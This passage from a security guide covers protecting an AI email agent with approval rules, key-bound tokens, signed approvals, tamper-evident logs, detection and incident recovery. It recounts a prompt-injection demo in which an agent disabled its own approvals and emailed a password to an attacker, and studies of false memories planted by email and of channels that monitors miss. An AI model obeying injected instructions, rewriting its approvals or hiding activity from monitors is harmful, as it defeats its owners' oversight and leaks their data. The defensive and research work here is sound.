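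In Zenity's demonstration, the prompt built an agent, connected it to services the employee had already authorised, and set every approval for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask". No new consent screen appeared, because the connections already existed. The preview also ran against the employee's real accounts. The new agent then checked the inbox every five minutes for further instructions from the attacker. It found a database password in Slack and emailed it to the attacker.

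Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and on 8 June OpenAI blocked this route of attack by removing the part of the address that carried the prompt. The more general mistake was letting the text that instructed the agent also determine whether anyone had to approve its actions.

In the accounts build, the approval rules are in the broker's configuration, and the broker has no operation for changing them. McKerchar recommends treating any change to an agent's tools, credentials or network rules as a high-privilege action. The agent may propose such a change, but a person has to review and apply it. The list of regular correspondents needs the same protection. If approving one reply to a new customer also added the customer to the list, an attacker would need to fool the bookkeeper only once. The approval screen shouldn't have an "always allow" button for the same reason.

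### Which of the 30 replies need a person

The split below is invented, like the other figures for the accounts mailbox.

| Kind of reply | Number a day | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payment status, to the supplier who issued the invoice | 16 | The broker, using a template |
| Acknowledgement, or a request for a missing invoice number | 5 | The broker, using a template |
| Explanation or dispute, in the agent's own words | 4 | A person |
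| Reply with an attachment | 2 | A person |
| First reply to a new correspondent | 2 | A person |
| Anything about bank details | 1 | A person, after a phone call |

The broker sends 21 replies a day without asking, and the bookkeeper reads the other nine. At two minutes each, plus the phone call, this takes him about 20 minutes instead of an hour. He would still read some 30,000 legitimate drafts for each hijacked session, so he will miss things. But the nine drafts differ from one another, and each has a visible reason for review, which should help him more than having fewer to read.

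The saving depends mostly on the templates. If the agent wrote those 21 replies in its own words, a recipient check could confirm only that they were going to the right people, and the company would have to either send them unread or have the bookkeeper read all 30.

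## Using cryptography to bind tokens, approvals and logs

Cryptography can tie the bookkeeper's approval to the exact message he read, so that the approval doesn't cover text changed between his phone and the mail service. It can also make a stolen token useless on another machine and show whether someone has altered a log. But it can't establish whether a properly authorised request is good for the company. A signature on an email that directs customers to a fraudster's bank account is just as valid as one on a legitimate email.

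Most of these methods use hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same one. To sign data, the signer uses a private key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that they signed the data and that it hasn't changed since.

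### Tokens that need a key

The tokens in the accounts build are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define tokens that work only with a particular private key. If a mail service supported the whole standard, RFC 9449, the broker would use it like this:

1. When the broker requests a token, it signs a short proof with its private key. The provider's token server ties the new token to the matching public key.
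2. For each later request, the broker signs a new proof. It contains the request's method (such as GET for reading), the web address without any search terms, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the access token.
3. The mail service checks the signature, compares the method and address with the actual request, and refuses a proof that is more than a few seconds or minutes old.
4. It also checks that the hash matches the token, and that the key behind the proof is the one the token is tied to.

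An attacker who copies only the token can't produce a proof. An attacker who also copies a proof can briefly reuse it for requests with the same method and address, unless the service records each proof's identifier and rejects repeats.

A DPoP proof can't serve as approval of a particular email because it doesn't cover the body of the request. Gmail uses one web address for sending every message, so a proof made for one reply would also match any other. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the standard simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect it.

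Mutual TLS ties a token to the connection instead. The client proves its identity with a certificate, as the server already does on an ordinary encrypted connection. Under *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, the token server links a hash of the client's certificate to the token. The mail service compares this hash with the certificate on the connection and must refuse the request if they differ. The client doesn't need a new proof for every request, and the connection protects the request body too. But the service must be configured in advance to ask for a certificate, because it receives the token only after the connection is set up.

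### Why the session must not hold the key

An attacker who hijacks a session that holds the private key can sign whatever he wants. Storing the key in a security chip stops him from copying it, but he can still have the chip sign proofs while his code is running. Fett and colleagues warn that he could also give proofs future dates and copy them elsewhere for later use. In their example, a bank employee prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, avoiding the bank's audit controls.

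A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service issued recently. Even without a nonce, proofs prepared for an access token stop working when the token expires, because each contains that token's hash.

In the accounts build, the key belongs in the token service or the broker, and neither should sign arbitrary requests for the session. A hijacked session can still misuse the broker's mail operations, because the broker signs the requests for those operations itself.

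### What Google and Microsoft support

Google supports part of this. Its token server can tie a refresh token to a key, and it requires a proof with a recent nonce at each renewal, according to the *DPoP Adoption Guide*. But the access token in the guide's examples is still a bearer token, valid for about an hour. The examples use Google Calendar and the guide doesn't name Gmail, but the feature probably works there too because Gmail's tokens come from the same server. Google's *Best Practices* strongly recommends DPoP for programs that handle highly sensitive data.

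The company should bind the token service's refresh tokens to a key and keep that key in a security chip. Someone who stole a backup of the machine running the service would have a refresh token they couldn't use. A stolen access token would still work from anywhere until it expired. At 12 messages a second, an hour is enough to copy all 40,000 messages.

None of Microsoft's several schemes suits the accounts broker well yet. *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* describes access tokens tied to a key, an HTTP method and a web address. Programs acting for a signed-in user need a Windows sign-in component to get these tokens, and the feature is experimental for server programs such as the broker. An older edition of the documentation lists Microsoft Graph as accepting them and uses the web address of a user's messages as an example, but a later edition leaves this out.

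Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* covers tokens tied to a certificate. This feature is in private preview and works only with application permissions. Even if Graph accepts these tokens, the company would have to restrict them to the accounts mailbox. The guide's sample server code compares certificates only if the client presents one, so a thief could skip the comparison by presenting none, unless the server separately requires a certificate.

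Microsoft can also tie a person's sign-in to a device. *Token Protection Extends to Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK Sessions* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that this protection now covers interactive command-line sessions with Graph. That helps administrators but not programs that run unattended. For the older mail protocols, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes key-bound tokens for SASL, the login framework that IMAP and SMTP use, but it is only a draft.

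Microsoft's *Acquiring access tokens protected with Proof-of-Possession* points out that binding protects an access token only if both the server that issues it and the service that accepts it support the scheme. For now, the company should assume that anyone with a stolen mail access token can use it until it expires. The company can still use mutual TLS on the connection it fully controls, between the session's machine and the broker. A relay outside the session's container would hold the certificate, so a session key copied to another computer wouldn't work there.

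### Macaroons: tokens that can only be narrowed

The scopes that Google and Microsoft offer can't restrict a token to one email thread. A macaroon, a kind of token that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, can carry such a limit. Anyone holding a macaroon can add limits to it, but nobody can remove them.

Macaroons use HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key, so that only someone with the key can calculate it. The broker starts with a secret K that only it knows and calculates

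s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each added limit then uses the previous result as its key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, limitᵢ)

The token consists of the identifier, the list of limits and the last result. Suppose a supplier's email arrives at 10:32 and the launcher has a macaroon for the accounts mailbox. It adds three limits and gives the session this token:

```
identifier: 8841
limit 1:    mailbox = accounts
limit 2:    thread = 5c19
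limit 3:    operations = read, reply
limit 4:    expires at 10:42
result:     s₄
```

An attacker would need s₃ to remove the time limit, but the session never receives s₃ and nobody can work it out from s₄. If the attacker deletes or edits a line, the results no longer match. The attacker can only add more limits, which doesn't help.

When the session uses the token, the broker recalculates the chain from K and compares the result with s₄. It then checks the request against every limit. It must refuse a token that contains a limit it doesn't recognize, because otherwise a misspelled "expires" would give the session unlimited time. The broker's other reading rules still apply within the thread.

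Gmail and Microsoft Graph don't check these limits. The broker's own token still opens the whole mailbox, so a bug in the broker can bypass every limit in the macaroon. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its limits names a key or certificate that the holder must prove it has.

With one agent and one broker, a random session key and a row in the broker's database would do the same job as a macaroon, and the company could cancel the key at any time by deleting the row. Macaroons become more useful when one program has to pass part of its access to another without contacting the broker. For example, a session could give a helper program a copy of its macaroon that allows reading but not replying.

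### Signing one exact email

When an agent drafts a reply that needs human approval, such as an answer to a supplier who disputes an invoice, the broker should be able to prove that a person approved that message and no other.

1. The broker assembles the message from separate fields: all recipients, including hidden copies, the subject, the body and the attachments. It adds a request number and an expiry time.
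2. It sends these fields to the bookkeeper's phone, a device the session can't reach.
3. The phone displays them and calculates a hash from what it displays.
4. The bookkeeper approves, and the phone signs the hash with a private key in its security chip.
5. The broker passes the message and the signature to the program that holds the sending token.
6. That program recalculates the hash from the message it is about to send. It sends the message only if the hash matches the signed one, the request number is new and the approval hasn't expired.

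The hash is

h = SHA-256(recipients ‖ subject ‖ body ‖ a₁ ‖ … ‖ aₖ ‖ number ‖ expiry)

where a₁ to aₖ are the hashes of the attachments and ‖ means joining the fields together. Each field needs its length in front of it. Otherwise the subject "Invoice 12" with the body "34 is paid" would give the same hash as the subject "Invoice 1234" with the body " is paid".

The phone has to calculate the hash itself. If it signed a hash supplied by the broker, an attacker who had broken into the broker could display one message and get a signature for another.

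The programs must also interpret the approved data the same way. Tracekit Box handles file changes much as the accounts broker would handle email. Its signer decides on each changed file, identified by its hash, before Tracekit Box writes anything. In testing, Ghosh found a kind of line in a change list that Tracekit Box read as creating or deleting a file, while Git, the standard tool for such lists, read it as naming an actual file. Tracekit Box now refuses such lines. Email has similar ambiguities, and two programs may interpret a message with two "To" lines differently. The sending program should therefore build the email from the approved fields and never accept a finished message.

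| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changing an account number after approval | The hash differs, so the message doesn't go out |
| Adding a hidden recipient or swapping an attachment | The hash differs, so the message doesn't go out |
| Sending the approved message twice | The sending program has already used that request number |
| Putting a false but believable statement in the draft | The bookkeeper signs it and it goes out |
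| Using an address with a lookalike letter from another alphabet | The bookkeeper may sign it and it goes out |
| Attaching a document that looks different in another program | The signature covers the file, whatever the recipient sees |

The signature prevents the first three attempts, which exploit the gap between approving and sending. The others deceive the person into approving, which the signature can't prevent. The phone can mark unfamiliar letters in an address, and the company can limit attachments to documents from its own accounting system. A false statement is harder to catch, especially for someone tired of approving drafts. An intruder who controls the broker can also falsify background information on the approval screen, such as the supplier's account number on file, so the phone should get that number directly from the accounting system.

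Recording approvals in the broker's database without a signature would be enough to protect against a hijacked session. A signature is worth the extra work because it also protects against an intruder who takes over the broker but not the sending program. This protection only works if the sending program builds the 21 daily template replies itself, using an invoice number and the accounting system. If it accepted any text that the broker labeled a template reply, the intruder could send messages without a signature.

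### Logs that reveal changes

An intruder who takes over the broker may want to delete the record of what he read. In a hash chain, each log entry contains a hash that covers the previous entry's hash and its own record:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, changing one record changes its hash and every later hash. But an intruder who controls the log can recalculate them all. Signing each entry prevents this only if the intruder can't use the signing key, and even then the intruder can delete the last few entries without breaking the chain.

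Tracekit, the program that decides and signs each action for Tracekit Box, also puts its records in a Merkle tree. It hashes the records, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every record. To prove that the tree contains a given record, Tracekit supplies only the hashes along the path to the root, about log₂ n of them for n records. Ghosh's demonstration run has 102 records in a tree of 5,978, so a proof takes at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

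The root can also go to a witness on another machine. The witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. An intruder who later rewrites a record covered by a signed root can't produce a tree consistent with that root. He can still add false records and change records the witness hasn't yet covered.

| Where Tracekit's signing key is | Who could forge a record |
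|---|---|
| Under the same user account as Tracekit Box's control program | Any program running under that account |
| Under its own account on the same machine | The machine's administrator, or anyone who takes over the account |
| Under its own account, with a witness on another machine | The same people, but the witness would expose changes to records it has covered |

In the demonstration, Tracekit confirmed that nobody had changed the records after it signed them. But the run had no witness, and the signing key was under the same account as the control program, so anyone with access to that account could have signed false records. The accounts company could run its witness with a different hosting provider, under an administrator's login that doesn't depend on the accounts mailbox.

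Even with a witness, a valid log shows only that the records haven't changed. Ghosh states that it doesn't prove the job was correct or harmless. The log may also be incomplete, so Tracekit Box stops a job when it can't save an essential record. Otherwise, an intruder could overload the log and then act unrecorded. Tracekit Box also tries to log how many records it lost.

Abdollahi and colleagues tie the chain of records in Airlock's outside ledger to an attested virtual machine, so a reader can check which software wrote it. A mail broker could wait for the ledger's signed receipt before sending each email, as Airlock does with new web connections, and could record reads in batches. Airlock adds a quarter of a second to a connection. The same delay per email would add a total of 7.5 seconds a day for someone sending 30 replies.

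The log should let the company work out after an incident what an attacker read or sent, but it shouldn't become a second copy of the mailbox. Tracekit's exported records replace the content of some entries with an HMAC. A plain hash would be riskier for short data, because an attacker could hash every possible value and look for a match. A British sort code and account number have 10¹⁴ possible combinations, and a computer testing ten billion a second would try them all in under three hours. To do the same with an HMAC, the attacker would also need the secret key.

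### Encrypting mail that the agent shouldn't read

Because a log doesn't stop anyone from reading the archive, the company can encrypt part of it with a key that neither the session nor the broker ever holds. A separate archiving program encrypts each message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with a staff public key. Only the staff's computers have the private key needed to decrypt the message keys. Anyone who steals the mailbox credential can download the encrypted messages but can't read them.

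It is best to encrypt the oldest mail first, because the broker already withholds messages more than 90 days old from the agent, so the agent loses no access. If the last 90 days account for 16,200 of the 40,000 messages, someone with a stolen token could not read the other 23,800. The originals must also be permanently deleted, including copies in the trash and in unencrypted backups. Permanent deletion in Gmail requires the full-access scope, so a person should run the archiving program from their own login every month or so to avoid storing another powerful credential.

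The mail service can search only the parts of an encrypted message that stay in plain text, usually the sender, date and subject. Staff can still search the full text with a mail program that decrypts messages and keeps an index on their own computers.

Encrypting recent mail would affect the agent more, because it couldn't find an invoice by its contents, summarise a dispute or answer a question about a contract. The company can keep search by exact invoice number if the archiving program stores HMAC(k, invoice number) beside each message. The broker holds k and can run this search without opening any mail. It can't match a mistyped number or "the invoice from last spring", and a hijacked session could still test whether particular invoice numbers exist.

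Some recent messages, such as payslips and signed contracts, are sensitive enough to encrypt even though the agent can then no longer read them. Few questions come up about these messages, and a person can answer them instead. If that person pastes the decrypted text into the agent's session, the agent and anyone controlling it can read it again. Password-reset emails need a different solution, because an attacker can use the link before the archiving program encrypts the email.

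Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from deleting messages, so the company still needs backups. It also needs an offline copy of the private key, because losing the key would make the encrypted mail permanently unreadable.

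## Detecting a compromise, cutting access and recovering

Encryption and backups limit what an intruder can do, but the company still has to detect the intruder and cut off access. Because it can't rely on a hijacked session's own reports, the company has to monitor activity at the broker, the model proxy, the kernel and the mail service.

### Signals from outside the session

The broker can log every request it refuses, how many messages each session reads, and any recipient the company has never written to. All of these can have innocent causes. For example, suppliers ask more questions at the end of the month, and a model may request an old message because a new email mentions it.

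Comparing the mail service's own record of mailbox access with the broker's log gives stronger evidence of a compromise. Every entry for the agent's credential in the mail service's record should match one in the broker's log. An entry with no match suggests that someone is using a stolen copy of the credential. The company should check in advance that its mail plan records reading as well as sending.

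Decoys can also help catch someone in the archive. In 1987, Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, planted fake military files to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace him. The accounts office could plant 20 emails from a made-up supplier. Each would contain a random reference number and a login for a web page that the company runs only to record who tries to log in.

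The model proxy checks everything the session sends to the model for the reference numbers. The broker should never give a session the emails that contain them, so a match means the reading rules have failed. Checking there is better than checking outgoing mail, because a hijacked model could translate or encode the text before sending it. Anyone who tries the login has probably read the archive, perhaps with a stolen token on their own computer.

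Decoys work best against an attacker who reads a lot. If he copies n of the N messages at random, the chance that he picks up at least one of d decoys is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

If a mailbox of 40,000 messages contains 20 decoys, an attacker who reads 2,000 messages at random has a 64% chance of opening at least one decoy, but an attacker who reads 200 has only a 10% chance. Real attackers search for valuable material, so the decoys should contain words like "password" and "bank details", though an attacker who wants one customer's invoices may still never open one.

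### What system calls reveal

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026), King, Zhang and colleagues tested whether system calls can reveal an attack that the agent's transcript doesn't show. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a new container. The attacks included tampered tool packages, instructions hidden in files, web pages and memory, and harmful requests from the user. Ten detectors scored the sessions after they ended, using the system calls, the application's records (the transcript and the list of tools), or both.

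The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. On kinds of attack left out of its training, XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both sources. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that the researchers trained on summaries of the system calls, had the best score, 0.922. Its score fell to 0.759 when they retrained and tested it with outside addresses and most temporary file names hidden, so some of the original score may have come from recognising details of the test setup.

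The best source of evidence depended on the attack. These are average scores for the ten detectors on kinds of attack that they had seen in training:

| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

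Three kinds of attack leave no trace in either source: altering only the content that a tool returns, signalling through the time between tool calls, and hiding data in white space. Monitoring system calls would similarly miss a fraudulent reply from a mailbox agent, because sending one takes the same calls as sending an honest reply.

King and colleagues also tried the default rules of Falco, a widely used open-source monitor. At least one rule fired in every session, harmless or not, because Claude Code routinely starts shells and writes hidden temporary files. On a different agent, three of the four trained detectors that the researchers tested still scored above 0.75, but the fourth fell to 0.662, mainly because the new agent kept its results in memory instead of in temporary files. A company that uses such a detector should retest it whenever the agent's software changes.

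The accounts session may not need a trained detector. Seccomp and Landlock already block most actions the session doesn't need, so the launcher can treat any blocked attempt as suspicious and stop the session. The monitor should run outside the container, where code in the session can't interfere with it.

### Alerts, automatic stops and false alarms

An alert doesn't limit the damage if the agent finishes before anyone reads the alert. Manus, for example, warned its owner about the emailed script only after running it. Half of the sessions in the kernel study lasted less than 8.8 seconds, and the detectors scored them only after they had ended. An attacker with a stolen token who reads 12 messages a second would read 10,800 in the 15 minutes it might take someone to respond, but only 12 if an automatic stop took effect after one second.

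The broker can still use a slow detector by holding each reply until the session has ended and the detector has scored it. A few seconds' delay doesn't matter for email. By then the session has already read the messages, but the stolen text hasn't left in a reply.

False alarms are a serious problem if a person has to investigate each one. On sessions with tampered tools, the trained Llama model caught 82.2% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of just under 1%. Let f be the false-alarm rate, n the number of sessions a year, r the share of attacks caught and s the number of compromises a year. The number of false alarms for each real one is then

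(f × n) / (r × s)

With 55,000 sessions and the earlier estimate of 0.11 compromises a year, a 1% false-positive rate gives about 6,000 false alarms for each real compromise, too many for anyone to keep investigating carefully.

Stopping one session takes much less staff time than investigating it. At the same rate, staff would get 1.5 emails a day, which they could answer in about three minutes. Closing the broker halts all the agent's work, so it should require stronger evidence than stopping a session. Otherwise, a stranger could shut the agent down by sending a suspicious email.

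| Signal | Automatic response | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an operation the broker doesn't offer | Stop the session | The model made up a tool name |
| A blocked system call or connection | Stop the session | A software update |
| The session reaches its reading quota | Stop the session and leave the email for staff | A long dispute |
| A new recipient | Hold the reply for a person | A new customer |
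| A high score from a trained detector | Hold the reply and leave the email for staff | An unusual attachment |
| Decoy text in a session | Stop the session and close the broker | A mistake in the reading rules |
| Mailbox access missing from the broker's log | Close the broker and call the person responsible | A crash before the broker wrote its log |

### Cutting off access

The response should begin with whatever can still do harm. The person in charge works from a device that the agent can't reach.

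1. Stop the session and the launcher, so that incoming mail doesn't start new sessions. Keep the logs and a copy of the container for investigation.
2. Close the broker, cancel its session keys and delete any replies waiting to go out.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens with the mail provider, in case the attacker has copied one.
4. Write down the time, and assume that the attacker can still use the mailbox until the last access token expires.
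5. Check the mailbox's settings now, and again after that token expires.

The fourth step is necessary because many access tokens are self-encoded, meaning they carry their own permissions and expiry time. The service accepts them without checking with the token server that they are still valid. *Revoking Access*, a guide for OAuth developers, gives this as the main reason to keep such tokens very short-lived. A service can instead check each token against a list of revoked ones, but the extra lookup isn't practical for every service.

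The owner of a Google account can revoke a program's access from the account's permissions page. According to a Google support reply in *Revoke refresh token through api* (2022), a refresh token also stops working after six months without use or, if it has Gmail scopes, when the password changes. Changing the password is therefore a useful second step, but it doesn't disable a service account key, which an administrator has to delete.

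Microsoft's access tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes. An administrator can revoke a user's refresh tokens, but a broker with application permissions normally has none. It uses a secret or certificate to get each access token, so the administrator has to remove that credential and disable the application. After certain events, some Microsoft services can reject a token before it expires, but only if the program using it supports this.

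Before an incident, the company should measure how long its own mailbox keeps accepting an access token after revocation. It can revoke a test token, then try the matching access token once a minute until the service refuses it.

Revoking tokens doesn't undo changes to the mailbox's settings:

| Setting | What an attacker may have left there |
|---|---|
| Forwarding addresses and rules | Copies of new mail going to him |
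| Filters | Warnings from the bank or customers moved out of sight |
| Delegates | Another account that can open the mailbox |
| App passwords | A login that needs no second factor |
| Connected apps | A second program with its own refresh token |
| Automatic replies | False payment details sent to everyone who writes |
| Recovery address and phone number | A way to take over the mailbox again |

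The easiest way to check these settings is to compare them with a copy saved when everything was in order. An administrator should list the rules with the provider's own tools, because ordinary mail programs don't always show all of them. This ten-minute check is worth doing even though the accounts agent's credential can't change settings, because the attacker may have found another way in.

### Secrets, linked accounts and false mail

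Next, the company has to work out what the attacker learned. The tamper-evident log lists the messages each session read. If the attacker stole the credential, the mail service's record is better evidence, because his own requests never went through the broker. If neither record is complete, the company should assume he read everything the credential could open.

The company then searches the messages the attacker may have read for passwords, access keys and login codes, and replaces any that still work. It can't replace other information, such as a supplier's bank details or a payslip, so it may have to warn the people concerned. In the UK and the EU, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

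Accounts whose password resets go through the mailbox need a separate check, even if the log shows no reset emails, because the attacker may have deleted them. The company should start with the account that controls its domain name, since whoever controls the domain can redirect all the company's mail. The hosting account, the bank and the tax authority come next. For each one, someone looks for recent logins and changes, sets a new password and logs out every device, because on many services a new password doesn't end existing logins.

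If the attacker sent false bank details, the company should deal with that first, because a bank has a better chance of stopping a payment in the first few hours. Someone else should work on the passwords at the same time. Staff should phone everyone who received a suspicious message, using numbers from the accounting system. A warning from the accounts mailbox may not convince anyone, because the fraudulent message came from the same address.

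The backup restores any mail that the attacker deleted. It would do the same after an accident like the one in Summer Yue's inbox.

### False memories planted by email

An agent that keeps notes between sessions can stay compromised even after its access is cut. In the Help Net Security interview, Thakker warns that an attacker may have left an instruction in the agent's memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, where the agent will read it in its next session.

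Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, measured how often a single email can plant a false memory. They wrote 108 test cases, each with a false fact or preference, an inbox containing one hostile email among ordinary ones, and a question for a later session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of doing so in its reply to the user, and later acted on the memory.

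The researchers trained a small model to write the emails, using 52 of the cases and an imitation agent they had built. They then tested it on the other 56, with one email per case and no feedback from the target.

| Agent and model | Success when checking mail in the background | Success when the user asked it to check mail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| NanoClaw with GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
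| Hermes with GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 or against Sonnet 4.6, so a test using only those attacks would have made both look safe. The accounts agent works in the background, where the trained attack did better against every agent in the table.

Existing defences often failed. A detector that read each incoming email missed 92% of the attacks. The injection-resistant model Meta-SecAlign saved the false memory in 49% of cases. A monitor that reviewed everything the agent did missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

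Zhang and colleagues also had the user ask the agent to describe what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate fell to 1.8% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to notice it in the agent's description and delete it.

These rates probably overstate the risk to an ordinary mailbox. The researchers started with 200 cases and kept only those in which the false memory, placed directly in OpenClaw's files, changed what GPT-5.4 did. The tests also began with the hostile email already in the inbox, so the results don't account for spam filters. Even at a tenth of these rates, an agent that reads 150 emails a day shouldn't be free to write its own memory.

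The accounts agent keeps no memory between sessions, so this attack has nothing to write to. If the company adds memory later, Matsuoka recommends treating every write as a security decision. The system should record each entry's source, store facts separately from instructions, and never let outside text create a permission. Before an entry leads to an important action, the system should check again that someone has authorised the action.

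### Rebuilding from a clean state

An attack can also persist outside the agent's memory. Matsuoka describes malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 software packages. The malware added a startup command to Claude Code's settings and a similar task to the settings of a code editor. Both ran before the user typed anything and collected credentials again. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed them.

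It is safer to replace the agent than to repair it:

1. Find the earliest suspicious email or login, and choose a saved version of the agent from before that date.
2. Rebuild the container, the attachment parser and the broker from that version, on new machines if the attacker may have run code.
3. Restore the instructions, tool list, reply templates and startup settings from the same version. Check the list of regular correspondents against the accounting system.
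4. Delete the agent's memory. If the office can't do without it, restore only entries that staff wrote before that date.
5. Issue new tokens, keys and certificates.
6. Move the hostile email, and any replies that quote it, to a place the agent can't read. Otherwise the rebuilt agent may read it again on its first day.
7. Fix the flaw that let the attack through, then reopen the broker for reading and drafts only. Allow sending again after a few quiet days.

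If nobody can establish when the attack began, a recent backup may also be compromised. The company should then rebuild the agent from the original source files and delete all of its memory.

### Routine duties

Each agent needs a named owner who can shut it down without asking permission, and a deputy for when the owner is away. The owner keeps a list of the agent's credentials, the accounts whose passwords can be reset through its mailbox, and the people to phone. A printed copy is useful because the electronic one may be in the compromised mailbox.

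The owner should also remove permissions that nobody uses. Google's six-month limit applies only to idle refresh tokens, so an attacker can keep a stolen one valid by using it. It takes a few minutes every three months to review the mailbox's connected apps and remove any that nobody can explain.

Sometimes a token stops working without warning. According to Unified.to, which sells software integrations, the error message doesn't always show why. The cause may be an attack, a password change or Google's limit of 100 live refresh tokens for each account and program. When a token fails, the broker should stop and notify the owner, who should find the cause before approving a new one.

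Twice a year, the owner should rehearse the shutdown from a phone or laptop that has no connection to the agent, using an administrator login whose password can't be reset through the accounts mailbox. The deputy should do it at least once. Both should time each step, including the wait for the old access token to expire, and check that staff can answer the day's mail without the agent.

The company should also rehearse an attack that is hard to notice. Thakker describes an exercise in which a support agent leaks other customers' records a few at a time over a week, in its replies to the attacker. The organiser reveals first a customer's complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, and finally the hostile message. At each stage, staff decide what to do using only what they know so far. Thakker warns against rehearsing only obvious incidents, such as one in which agents on an engineer's account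 spent about $500,000 on cloud services in 36 hours, which was eventually discovered through the bill.

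## Testing the layers and calculating the remaining exposure

A rehearsal tests whether staff can shut the agent down, but not whether the broker blocks what its rules forbid or whether the sandbox is running. The broker or the sandbox can fail without anyone noticing, because the agent answers suppliers just as well when a control is broken.

### Replacing the model with a hostile script

The design assumes that an attacker chooses every output of a compromised session, so the company can test the layers without finding a jailbreak. The company replaces the model with a script that returns hostile tool calls in the model's format. In a test copy of the accounts build, the model proxy connects to this script instead of to Anthropic. Everything else uses the same software and rules as the live agent.

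The test copy needs a dummy mailbox at the same mail service, with its own token. The company fills it with a few hundred messages from made-up suppliers, plus a password-reset email. The company controls every address involved, so a message that gets out harms nobody. The script should never run against the real mailbox, where a failed test would be a security incident.

A second script runs inside the session's container, because an attacker who exploits the session's software can run code as well as make tool calls. Together, the scripts should cover every attacker goal in the threat model.

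| Goal | What the scripts try | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the credential | Search all readable files and settings for the test token | They find nothing |
| Read the archive | Request another supplier's messages, then one message more than the quota | The broker refuses both |
| Send data out | Add a second recipient; connect to a test website; look up a name | Nothing arrives at the test addresses |
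| Impersonate the owner | Put new bank details in a reply | The broker holds the reply for a person |
| Reset passwords | Request the planted reset email | The broker withholds it |
| Persist | Request a filter; leave a file for the next session | No filter exists, and the next session starts without the file |
| Destroy mail | Request deletion and a move to the trash | The mailbox holds as many messages as before |

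The tester should check the dummy mailbox and the receiving addresses as well as the broker's response, because a faulty broker could send a message and then report an error. The test also has to check that an ordinary question from a supplier gets a correct reply, since otherwise a broker that refuses everything would pass.

Testing a rate limit takes several calls in a row. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services in which a rule can let an agent post to Slack three times in 10 minutes. The fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule. A good test would make some posts from a shell command and others from a Python program, because Strands Box keeps one history for both and the limit should cover them together. Rules can't take into account reads and writes to files that the owner grants to the agent directly, because those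 operations never reach the policy engine.

Microsoft found a similar gap in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. An action the company had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel that skipped the check. For the accounts agent, the script should also start two sessions at the same time. If both read the hourly count before either adds to it, the broker may send more than the limit allows.

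### What 13 checks can cover

Tracekit Box has a test suite of this kind, which runs each time its developers change the code. Ghosh reports that all 13 checks passed on 26 October 2026, in 28.47 seconds. One check lists the virtual machine's network connections and passes only if the list contains just the internal one that every machine has. Another sends a request to the address where cloud companies hand out credentials and passes only if the request is refused. A third puts a secret's placeholder in the wrong header, and a fourth tries to kill the signer. The last one stops the virtual machine, copies its changes out and verifies the signed record.

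Most of the checks on individual controls take a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to run them less often. But each covers only one representative case. For example, the suite requests one forbidden address in one form. Smaller tests cover the many other ways of writing such an address, as does fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzzing found nine flaws, one of them in a run after the main campaign had ended. A company that writes its own broker should therefore keep fuzzing the code that reads requests from the session.

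Ghosh also states that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. The 13 checks show that known attacks fail against the current version, and they are mostly useful for catching later changes that break the containment.

### Testing each layer alone

When every layer is on, the first one to refuse a request prevents the test from reaching the others. If the reading rule stops the script from getting another supplier's invoice, the rules for sending go untested. The tester has to repeat the attack with only one layer switched on at a time.

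Suppose a stranger's email starts a session, and the script then tries to send that stranger another supplier's invoice. With only the reading rule on, the script can't get the invoice. With only the recipient rule on, the script can read the invoice and send it to the stranger, because the rule allows replies to whoever wrote the email. The recipient rule is therefore no backup for the reading rule in this attack, although a list of the company's controls would count both. The template rule is a backup, because the broker holds any reply in the agent's own words for a person to review.

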